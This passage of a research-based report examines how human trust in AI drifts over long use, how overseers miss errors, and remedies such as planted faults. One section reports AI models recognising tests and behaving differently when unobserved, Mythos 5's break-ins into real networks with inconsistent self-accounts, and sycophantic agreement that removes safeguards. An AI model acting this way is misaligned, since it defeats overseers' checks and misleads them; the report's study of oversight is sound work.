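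People who trust AI more may be especially satisfied with such work. Before the task, Ma and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating to it, including when the stakes were high or nobody was supervising. Participants with higher scores tended to be more confident in their output afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly). But the scores were not significantly related to how complete or valid graders judged the notebooks to be.

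With only 20 people in the sample, the true correlation with confidence could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Only 17 notebooks could receive a validity score, too few for a correlation below about 0.48 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and quality. People with more expertise also tended to trust the agent more, so part of their confidence may have come from their own skill. Ma and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating. Each participant attended one session, so the study cannot show how trust or confidence changes with use.

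Confidence also affects how an overseer interprets her own record. Of the 12 novices in the study, seven let the agent make more of the decisions than they had said they usually would, and none let it make fewer. If an engineer counts a glance as a check, she will overestimate *n* as well as *d*.

### Does an agreeable manner raise trust over time?

A sycophantic system tends to agree with its users whether or not they are right. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with such a system rated their trust in its performance 6% to 8% higher, and their trust in its morals 6% to 9% higher, than people who used a less agreeable one. But these differences followed a single interaction.

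In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. These differences were present from the start and lasted, but did not grow. The only rating that rose over the three weeks was how well people felt the chatbot understood them.

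The best evidence from repeated use therefore suggests that trust gets an early boost that persists but doesn't keep growing. This evidence is indirect, since helpfulness and willingness to act on advice are not the same as trust. The participants were also members of the public seeking personal advice, which seldom has a right answer they could check. An expert overseer might recognize flattery sooner, or might enjoy it just as much.

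Agreeableness could hide failures from an overseer in another way. Suppose the engineer wrongly tells her agent that a security check is redundant. An objection would give her a chance to notice her mistake. If the agent instead agrees and removes the check, she will approve the change because it is exactly what she asked for.

Persuasive explanations can still reduce trust in an AI system once people recognise them as wrong. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports an experiment in which some of an AI system's explanations were misleading. Participants tended to trust the system less on the next task after longer runs of misleading explanations they had detected, and more after longer runs of correct ones. This is roughly what we would expect if people kept a running tally of the system's successes and failures, but such a tally would not protect them from misleading explanations they fail to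 detect.

### Harm that no single case shows

Sometimes an AI's outputs are each acceptable but harmful together. Suppose each of an agent's changes is correct but duplicates a little existing code, so that all later work on the product takes 0.1% longer. No sensible reviewer would reject a change for that, but after a thousand such changes, the same work takes 2.7 times as long. An engineer who read every line could still have recorded no failures, because she checked the changes one at a time.

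Ibrahim and colleagues found a possible example among their chatbot users. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small, and the two groups spent about as much time with other people. But users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them, so anyone judging it by those conversations would have been reassured. The researchers could detect the effect only because they had a comparison group, which an individual user or overseer doesn't have.

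An overseer's loss of skill can be another slow harm of this kind, and it would make her worse at noticing the others.

### Systems that behave differently when watched

Someone who checked enough outputs, looked over a long enough period or knew what to look for would find all the failures described so far. These checks can miss failures if a system behaves differently when it has signs that someone is testing or watching it, because its observed record is then not a sample of its unobserved behaviour.

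Let *s* be the share of actions that take place under observation. The overall failure rate is

*s · (failure rate when watched) + (1 − s) · (failure rate when unwatched)*

Suppose an overseer watches 5% of a system's actions, and the system never fails when watched but fails 10% of the time otherwise, for an overall failure rate of 9.5%. A thousand observations without a failure would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for watched actions, and 100,000 would lower that bound to 0.003%. Neither bound applies to the other 95% of actions, so the overseer's growing confidence in the system would have no basis.

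The engineer can avoid this problem by picking finished changes at random, as long as nothing about a task reveals whether she will pick it. The agent then has no signal to respond to, and the bound still applies. The risk is greater if she always reads payment code and never reads dashboard code. It is greater still when people judge a system by pre-release tests and then rely on it in ordinary use, because tests often look different from real work.

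Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and the newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors. Some of the apparent skill can come from irrelevant cues, such as the writing style of the model that produced a transcript, and Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

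A model may also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only those remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer likewise warns that its own model's silence about being tested is not evidence that it is unaware.

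A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act on that recognition. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that "evaluation awareness" is probably a collection of partly related phenomena, so evidence of one does not establish the others. However, there is some evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions.

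METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model's misbehaviour contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible.

A system can also behave worse because it treats its situation as a test. In July, Anthropic largely explained its models' break-ins this way, because their written reasoning often described the real systems as part of a simulation. It later withdrew part of that explanation. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made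 such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote.

Questioning Mythos 5 did not settle the matter, because it gave inconsistent answers about whether its actions might have done harm and admitted the possibility more readily when told that no outside observer would see its reply. The two newer models that took harmful actions in roughly 30% of simulated runs did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. Repeating the simulation would let Anthropic measure that rate more precisely, but it would not show how often the models would do the same on a real network.

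## Why can short controlled studies miss these changes?

Suppose researchers want to know how often reviewers notice a coding agent's mistakes, and the agent gets 0.5% of its outputs wrong. They invite people in for an hour and have each person judge 40 outputs. The chance that a participant meets any error at all is

*1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%*

The other 82% of participants are shown no errors, so the researchers can't tell which of them are careful. A participant would have to judge about 600 outputs to have a 95% chance of getting at least one error. At the same pace of 40 an hour, that would take 15 hours.

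Recruiting more people is expensive too. To have a good chance of distinguishing a group that catches 80% of errors from one that catches 60%, researchers need about 80 errors in each group. If the agent is wrong 0.5% of the time and each person reviews 40 outputs, that takes 400 people per group. If the agent were wrong 30% of the time, each person would see 12 errors, and seven people per group would see as many as those 400.

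Experimenters therefore raise the error rate. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants worked through 30 problems with an AI system that was right 71% or 64% of the time, depending on the version. The insect classifier described earlier was wrong on more than half of its images.

People who notice that many errors learn to distrust the system more than they would in daily use. In the running tally, where failures weigh three times as much as successes, trust settles at 0.45 for a system that is right 71% of the time and at 0.99 for one that is right 99.5% of the time. Study participants using the first system have good reason to keep checking it, but a daily user of the second may have stopped. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, so a study with a 30% error rate probably overstates the share of errors the same people would catch at work.

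### What an hour leaves out

Short studies also give habits little time to form. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) lists experiments that found overreliance, in which each participant made 20 to 50 decisions. The experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also had 50. An engineer who reviews 24 changes a day makes 50 decisions in about two days and 6,000 in a year.

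Some changes appear even in short studies. Zhang describes an experiment in which 47 people read short biographies and decided each subject's profession with a recommendation from an AI system. Some made all 50 decisions in one session, and others made them in ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Over time, people in both groups accepted more wrong recommendations and spent less time on each decision.

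Zhang had suspected that long, tiring sessions cause overreliance. But overreliance also rose in the group that took breaks, so tiredness is unlikely to be the whole cause, and Zhang suggests that familiarity with the system may be enough. The result is useful evidence about the direction of change, but 50 decisions are too few to establish whether overreliance would level off, keep rising or reverse once someone had suffered from a bad decision.

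Most participants in such experiments are students or crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. Experts are better at recognising errors in their own field, although Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts too. Laboratory results may therefore predict the direction of an effect in experts better than its size.

A participant also has no queue building up, no colleague waiting for an approval and no career to protect. The absence of these pressures is harder to correct for because they don't always work in the same direction. Fear of blame seems to have made some Kentucky judges override their risk score, while a code reviewer under pressure has reasons to accept the AI's output.

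Experiments usually keep the system the same throughout, because changing it would make participants' answers harder to compare. A few vary its accuracy between sessions, as the house-hunting study did. But participants still don't have time to learn the system's weak points in the detail that a year of use allows, which is knowledge an update can make obsolete.

Participants also know that researchers will examine their answers, so they may try harder than they normally would. That effort is easier to sustain for an hour than for a month, and many of the drivers in the car studies became less attentive even though cameras were recording them. Crowd workers on a fixed fee have the opposite incentive, since finishing quickly raises their hourly pay.

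Finally, many studies rely on self-reports. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report that 75% of participants who had a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot about their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice, but the researchers did not observe whether they had.

### Six questions about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers randomly gave some participants access to an AI model, deliberately choosing one that got these questions wrong almost every time.

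The researchers used advice that was almost always wrong to rule out the possibility that people were sensibly following good advice. If the advice were usually right, a person who stopped saying "I don't know" might simply have found a better source.

In the last three experiments, some participants also had money at stake. They gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer:

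| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of any stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: as 3, but AI answers always shown | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI access answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with access must have got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own. Yet in the second experiment, people with AI access had an average confidence of 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

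Financial incentives helped a little in the third experiment. People asked for advice less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. But they still answered most questions and got them wrong. At those rates, they would lose about 36 cents on average over the six questions, while people without AI would lose about 3 cents and anyone who declined every question would lose nothing.

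An engineer's equivalent of "I don't know" might be passing a change to a colleague who knows that part of the code. If the effect extends to experts, she may start doing this less on the day she gets the agent. A study that began that day and followed her for a year could miss the change because it had already happened. The experiment is therefore a reason to measure people before they get the system, which few of the long-running records allow.

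The experiment is much weaker evidence about her twelfth month. An engineer whose agent was almost always wrong would learn this from failed builds and stop using it, but the participants had little chance of recognising a false detail about a film they barely remembered. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right. They also can't attribute the effect to trust, because people may have trusted the model or may have felt that guessing was less risky with an answer available.

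### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested it in three experiments with seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

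Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot on each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to be wrong | 31.5% |

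People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions, and when its advice was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer on their own. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, its wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations.

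Using the chatbot was also reasonable overall, because people with access to it would average about 51% correct, slightly more than people without it, even though it was wrong about half the time. At the same level of reliance, access would help as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Someone who defers to a system that is right 99.5% of the time will nearly always gain from it, so the experiment can't show that such a person relies on it too much. Whether they do depends on how much harm the remaining errors cause.

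In a later experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate but did not clearly change how often they followed wrong advice (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit). The time pressure lasted for only seven questions, so this is weak evidence about reviewers who always have more work waiting.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people received money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often. The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

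The result fits the earlier pattern in which quick feedback helps people match their reliance to a system's performance. But people soon learn to be careful when feedback shows that a system is wrong half the time. At an error rate of 0.5%, almost every message would confirm that an engineer had been right to accept the system's output, and the engineer could learn to stop checking.

In Shaw and Nave's study, people who trusted AI more also followed more of its wrong advice. But the researchers measured trust after the questions, so following the chatbot may also have influenced the trust ratings.

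Shaw and Nave describe their experiments as a snapshot and ask whether trust would grow or weaken with repeated use. Wharton Executive Education (2026) still presents the findings as having significant implications for anyone who manages people. The findings give managers a reason to check whether their staff adopt wrong AI answers without much thought. But managers can't use them to estimate how often an expert who has used AI for a year does so, because that expert has seen thousands of outputs and may know which ones to doubt.

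### What short experiments do better

Despite these weaknesses, short controlled studies have two advantages that most workplace records lack, the first of which is random assignment. Access to the AI was assigned at random in Marcoccia's experiments, so cautious people were about equally common in both groups, and caution can't explain the difference between them. In Anthropic's usage data, by contrast, the people who reached 750 sessions may have been unusually willing to approve things from the start.

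The other advantage of short controlled studies is that the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong. Shaw and Nave could therefore count how often people followed bad advice, whereas Yu and colleagues could see that reviewers approved more code but not whether the code was faulty.

Researchers can also repeat a short experiment within weeks if they find a flaw in it, but they can't rerun Kentucky's bail reform with one detail changed. The live model failed to respond to about 10% of requests in Marcoccia's first experiment, so the second used recorded answers. When money had little effect in the second, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question in the third. They had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but the three experiments did not support this.

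Taken together, experiments can also correct simple theories, such as the idea that people generally avoid algorithms or generally prefer them. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews evidence from experimental economics since 2020 and finds that people sometimes underuse helpful AI and sometimes rely too much on flawed systems.

The strengths of short experiments and field records are nearly opposite:

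| | Short experiment | Field record |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the AI | Decided by chance | Decided by users, employers or a launch date |
| Which outputs are wrong | Known in advance | Often unknown, or known months later |
| Error rate | Often 30% or more | The system's real rate |
| Length | Often 20 to 50 decisions | Months or years |
| People | Mostly students and crowd workers | The system's actual users |
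| Workload, colleagues and blame | Mostly absent | Present, but hard to separate |
| The system | Usually fixed | Changes with updates |

Field records can also lack a comparison group, as the Polish colonoscopy study did.

### When the people change between measurements

A study can also measure a group repeatedly without measuring the same people each time. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The number of participants went from 21 to 36 to 23 because some people left and others joined.

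The share of people who used AI every day rose from 52.4% (11 of 21) in the first survey to 95.7% (22 of 23) in the third. Some people probably did start using AI more, but these percentages alone can't show how many, because people may have left or joined between surveys. In an extreme case, nine of the ten people who did not use AI daily could have left and 11 daily users joined, which would produce the same figures without anybody changing their habits.

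The accuracy figures have a similar problem. Hümmer and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 95.2% on the simplest of four mathematical problems to 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8% on the hardest. The first three percentages match whole numbers of people out of 21, but the last matches 11 out of 23. The percentages may therefore describe different groups of people, perhaps because some skipped questions.

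The researchers describe the study as exploratory. They had no control group, recruited whoever was available and did not test the changes statistically. Following the same 21 people would have been more informative than adding newcomers, even if some had dropped out, because the researchers could have compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones.

### Is reliance the right thing to measure?

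A longer study with a stable sample could still measure the wrong thing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses a common method in which participants make a yes-or-no judgement with fixed AI advice, and researchers record whether they followed the advice and whether it was right. Participants answer correctly only when they follow right advice or override wrong advice, so the score for appropriate reliance is the same as the share of correct answers. By that measure, the engineer in the earlier example who approved everything scored higher than her more careful colleague.

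Zhang also discusses Fok and Weld's objection that judging reliance by its outcome can penalise a sensible decision. Accepting advice from a system that is nearly always right may be the best strategy even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the system was likely to do better than the person on that decision. This standard is fairer, but Zhang points out that researchers often have no clear way to apply it in an experiment.

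*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to measures of trust, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task in studies of systems that advise clinicians. In practice, doctors often have options besides accepting or rejecting a recommendation. They may adopt part of a recommended treatment, or respond to a doubtful diagnosis by ordering another test. An experiment that only lets them accept or reject would record a doctor who wanted another test as either misled by the system or overriding it, although she did neither.

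Another objection is that the AI may have a different role in the experiment than at work. A doctor may study an AI's diagnosis carefully in an experiment, but in a hospital the same diagnosis may be useless if it appears after she has ordered treatment. A system can also be valuable in ways that aren't measured by how much she relies on it, for example by helping her explain a decision to a patient.

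In most reliance experiments, participants must judge whether each AI recommendation is right or wrong. The airline pilots Zhang interviewed rejected that role because it would add to their work in a difficult situation, although they also said they would not trust AI blindly.

Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to decide which behaviour matters and then study it in a realistic setting, but they don't propose abandoning these measures. For overseers who mainly approve or reject, as in code review, reliance is still close to the behaviour that matters, provided researchers also count partial acceptance and requests for more information.

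Failing to measure skill is a more serious omission for long-term oversight. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, argues that even the few studies that follow people over time mostly measure whether participants rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. An overseer could judge every output correctly now while losing the practice she will need later.

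A good result in one session may also not last. Experimenters have reduced overreliance with prompts that make people stop and think before they accept advice, but de Jong warns that people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking. The prompts also take time, which people can spare much more easily in an experiment than in a workplace that rewards speed.

### A study that would combine both strengths

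Studies that use random assignment can also be long. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 people and contacted them again later. A software company could do something similar for much longer, with its own reviewers doing their ordinary work.

Suppose a study randomly divides 120 code reviewers into four groups of 30. The groups start reviewing an AI agent's code in months 1, 4, 7 and 10, and before then they review only code written by people. The researchers follow each group for a year. The groups still waiting to start show what happens over the same months without the agent.

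In month 10, the company would have reviewers in their first, fourth, seventh and tenth months with the agent, all using the same version. If the more experienced groups check less, an improvement in the agent can't explain the difference. Yu and colleagues could not make this comparison with their data.

To measure how well reviewers check changes, the researchers would plant a fault in 1 of every 200, including changes written by people. A reviewer who handles 24 changes a day would receive two or three planted faults a month, and each group would receive about 72. That is nearly enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%. Combining the groups by months of experience would give about 288 planted faults for each month of experience, roughly enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. The study would need more reviewers if some caught nearly every fault and others almost none,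 because each person's results would then be less informative.

Every three months, all the reviewers would also examine a set of changes without AI assistance. They would know that some contained faults and could take as much time as they wanted. As with the test described earlier, comparing the results with their daily catch rate would help separate lost skill from lapsed attention or lack of time. The groups still waiting for the agent would show how much test results changed without it. A short weekly trust questionnaire would show whether reviewers' opinion of the agent had also changed.

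The design has its own problems. If the agent's real error rate is also 0.5%, the planted faults double the number of errors reviewers see, which could make them more careful. Before the work reaches a customer, someone must remove every planted fault that reviewers missed. Reviewers would have to agree to take part, so they would know that some faults were planted, though not which ones. If they believed their managers could see individual results, they might check the work to get a better appraisal, so the researchers would have to keep those results from the company.

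## What keeps trust in line with reliability over long periods?

A remedy helps only if it addresses the reason a person has stopped checking properly. A shorter queue gives a rushed reviewer more time, but it does little for one who no longer knows how to find faults. Even a well-chosen remedy may stop working once people get used to it, so a test lasting one afternoon is not enough to show that it will help someone who supervises a system for years.

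### Planting errors on purpose

Airports have long planted false threats in the work of security screeners, who inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, knives and bombs. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray of a prohibited item into the image of a real bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitoring by the psychologist Donald Broadbent.

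*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The share they caught rose during that time, so there was no sign that they grew indifferent to the planted images. But all the screeners worked with planted images throughout, so nobody knows how they would have done without them. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, which left many in use for a long time. Screeners may have learned to recognise these, and the study could not separate this familiarity from real improvement.

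The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of these in the X-ray images. Screeners who caught more planted items also tended to catch more real ones. However, they caught a larger share of the planted items, so a screener who finds 90% of those probably finds a smaller share of real threats.

Some planted items are easier to find because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. In 34% of them, the item fitted badly into the image or was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. A screener could learn to spot the fakes instead of the threats. But the effect on catch rates seems small. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) later tested 83 screeners in *Evaluating Artifact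 Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* and estimated that removing items at odd angles would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Laboratory experiments provide the comparison that the airport records lack. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that Wolfe and colleagues had tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and that only one increased detection. That remedy added bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that mixing in known targets reliably reduced misses, but the results suggest that the known targets must resemble the real ones. If this applies to code review, planting bugs that cause simple crashes will not help an engineer find security holes.

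The same experiments suggest that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, not by providing feedback. Planted errors may therefore keep people alert without making their trust better calibrated. A reviewer who finds planted faults every week may search harder but learn nothing about how often the agent itself fails.

Adding a second reader may work as well as planting cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people examine each image. Screeners also search for threats themselves rather than checking a machine's output, so their results are only indirect evidence about people who oversee AI.

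### What a few planted errors say about one person

Planted errors also measure how well someone checks, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%.

If she reviews 24 changes a day and 1 in 200 contains a planted fault, even this rough estimate takes eight months:

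| Who is measured | Planted faults caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% | 8 months |
| One reviewer | 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | 3 years and 4 months |
| 30 similar reviewers together | 360 of 600 | 56% to 64% | 8 months |

A company can therefore learn fairly quickly whether its reviewers as a group are missing too much, but not which of them need help. If it retrained everyone who caught fewer than 12 of 20 faults, it would retrain about one in nine of the reviewers who really catch 70%. It would also pass a quarter of those who catch only 50%.

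Airports can measure individuals better because they can test each screener many times. In a study by Buser and colleagues, each screener saw an average of 345 planted images every six months. While catch rates were below 90%, about 100 images per person gave a reliability of about 0.7, meaning that about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is enough to compare groups, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. As scores rose and became more alike, screeners needed more images to reach the same reliability. In the last six months of the study, more than half had not seen enough images to reach even 0.7.

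Someone also has to use the results. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that airports had not sent complete results to a national database, which made the results less useful for training.

### Fewer requests and different reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They collect remedies from research on automation and add some of their own. Theirs is a position paper that tests none of these remedies. Yu and colleagues also recommended auditing long runs of approvals. The evidence for the main changes to workload and roles is uneven:

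| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent take routine actions without asking | Too many requests | Proposed, with support from Turan's simulation |
| Show related actions together as one batch | Scattered requests that are hard to judge singly | Proposed |
| Breaks and rotation | Tiredness and habit | Breaks tested on airport screeners, with mixed results |
| Audits of long approval streaks | Lapses that nobody notices | Proposed |
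| Keep the reviewer separate from whoever gains by approval | Incentives to approve | Proposed |

Of these, only making fewer requests reduces the reviewer's work. A batch of 20 changes needs one click instead of 20, but the reviewer still has just as much to read. A rule about which actions count as routine can also be too broad, as when users of a coding agent allowed every shell command to stop the prompts.

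The evidence for **breaks** is weaker than their widespread use suggests. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection before a break or another task. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, compared screeners who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes with others who worked for an hour without a break, and found no difference in performance. In a four-month field study, screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, and the share of planted items they caught fell during a session only when they had many images to inspect per minute. Breaks may therefore matter most when people are rushed.

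These results concern tiredness within an hour. Rotating a reviewer away from an agent for a month is meant to interrupt a habit that took a year to form, and Buser did not test whether it does. Rotation also means losing the experienced reviewer's knowledge of where the agent tends to fail, which her replacement would have to learn.

A long approval streak does not show that a reviewer is careless. If an agent gets 1% of its changes wrong, even a reviewer who catches every fault has a 37% chance of approving 100 changes in a row. To find out whether a reviewer is missing faults, an auditor has to recheck the approved changes. An auditor who misses nothing has a 63% chance of finding a fault among 100 changes if the reviewer approves everything, and an 18% chance if the reviewer catches 80% of faults. One audit is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer, but a company that audits many streaks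 can learn whether long ones usually contain more faults.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each change, disagree less often or stop asking for more information when more is at stake. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game the measure. A reviewer could leave a change open for five minutes while she answers email, much as the Tesla drivers nudged the wheel to silence a reminder.

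**Role separation** addresses incentives that can discourage careful checking. A reviewer whose own project is waiting for a change has a reason to approve it that a reviewer from another team lacks. But a separate reviewer may know less about the code and so examine it less closely. Separation also achieves little if the reviewer's manager counts completed reviews, so Mitchell and colleagues want companies both to separate roles and to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny.

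### Telling people how uncertain the system is

An overseer could better match her trust to a system's reliability if the system showed how uncertain its outputs were. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Missing Pieces* with 51 gig drivers who carried passengers or delivered food. A scheduling tool recommended working hours and estimated earnings, and drivers could use it for seven days within two weeks.

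The tool had four versions. One gave a single estimate for the week, and another gave an estimate for each day. The other two gave a range from a bad week to a good one, in one case with more cautious wording about what "a driver following this schedule" would earn. Trust scores run from 1 to 5, and the reliance score from 0 to 1:

| Version | Trust before use | Daily trust | Trust after seven days | Daily reliance |
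|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weekly estimate | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 0.32 |
| Daily estimates | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 0.60 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Ranges with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 0.59 |

The scores can be compared only within a column, because the trust questions changed between stages and every column except the first contains estimates from statistical models.

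Showing earnings estimates as ranges significantly raised drivers' trust before they had used the tool. Chen and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a range shows that an estimate could be wrong. In the later measurements, trust did not differ significantly between the version with ranges and the version with a single estimate. By then, drivers could compare the estimates with their own earnings, and they trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it predicted. The early effect may have faded as they gained experience, but only 33 drivers completed all seven days, so the later scores may also have missed people who had lost trust and dropped out.

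Daily estimates and cautious wording were associated with significantly more reliance than the single estimate, even though trust in those versions was no higher. Dropouts also complicate this result. A driver counted as relying on the tool only if she planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed that day's survey. A driver who stopped answering surveys but kept following the schedule would count as not relying on the tool.

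The drivers were not expert overseers, and the study did not test whether any version made trust match the tool's accuracy. Of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges, three said they focused to some extent on the optimistic figure. A reviewer who sees that an agent is "70% to 95% confident" could likewise focus too much on the 95%.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to prevent overreliance is to have people record their own judgement before they see the system's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its answer before forming their own. In code review, an engineer could write down which parts of a change look risky before reading the agent's summary.

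Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of prompt with 199 people. They compared simple explanations of the AI's advice with three designs meant to make people think, one of which asked for an initial decision before showing the advice. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. This is a problem for long-term use because people look for ways around a tool they dislike.

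The credit-rating studies described earlier suggest another limit. Participants always answered before seeing the AI's advice, but their answers still became less independent of it, and the prompt is mainly meant to preserve that independence.

De Jong's warning about repeated prompts applies here too, since an engineer can meet the requirement by writing "looks fine" before every summary. Neither the experiment nor the credit-rating studies lasted long enough to show whether experts do this after months of use. A company could find out by planting faults and comparing the share that engineers catch with and without the prompt, in the first month and again in the twelfth.

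### Scheduled work without AI

To keep overseers able to judge the work, Mitchell and colleagues propose that they regularly do the underlying task without AI.

Working unaided can restore attention within a session. In a laboratory flight simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Some of them did the automated task themselves for ten minutes, and after returning it to the automation they detected significantly more of its failures than before. The experiment did not test whether such breaks still help after months, or whether they preserve skill.

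In both the Polish and the Japanese colonoscopy studies, doctors kept doing some examinations without AI, but only the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell. If AI caused that drop, regular unaided work was not enough to maintain their skill. Neither study assigned doctors to different amounts of unaided work, so we can't tell how much practice would be enough.

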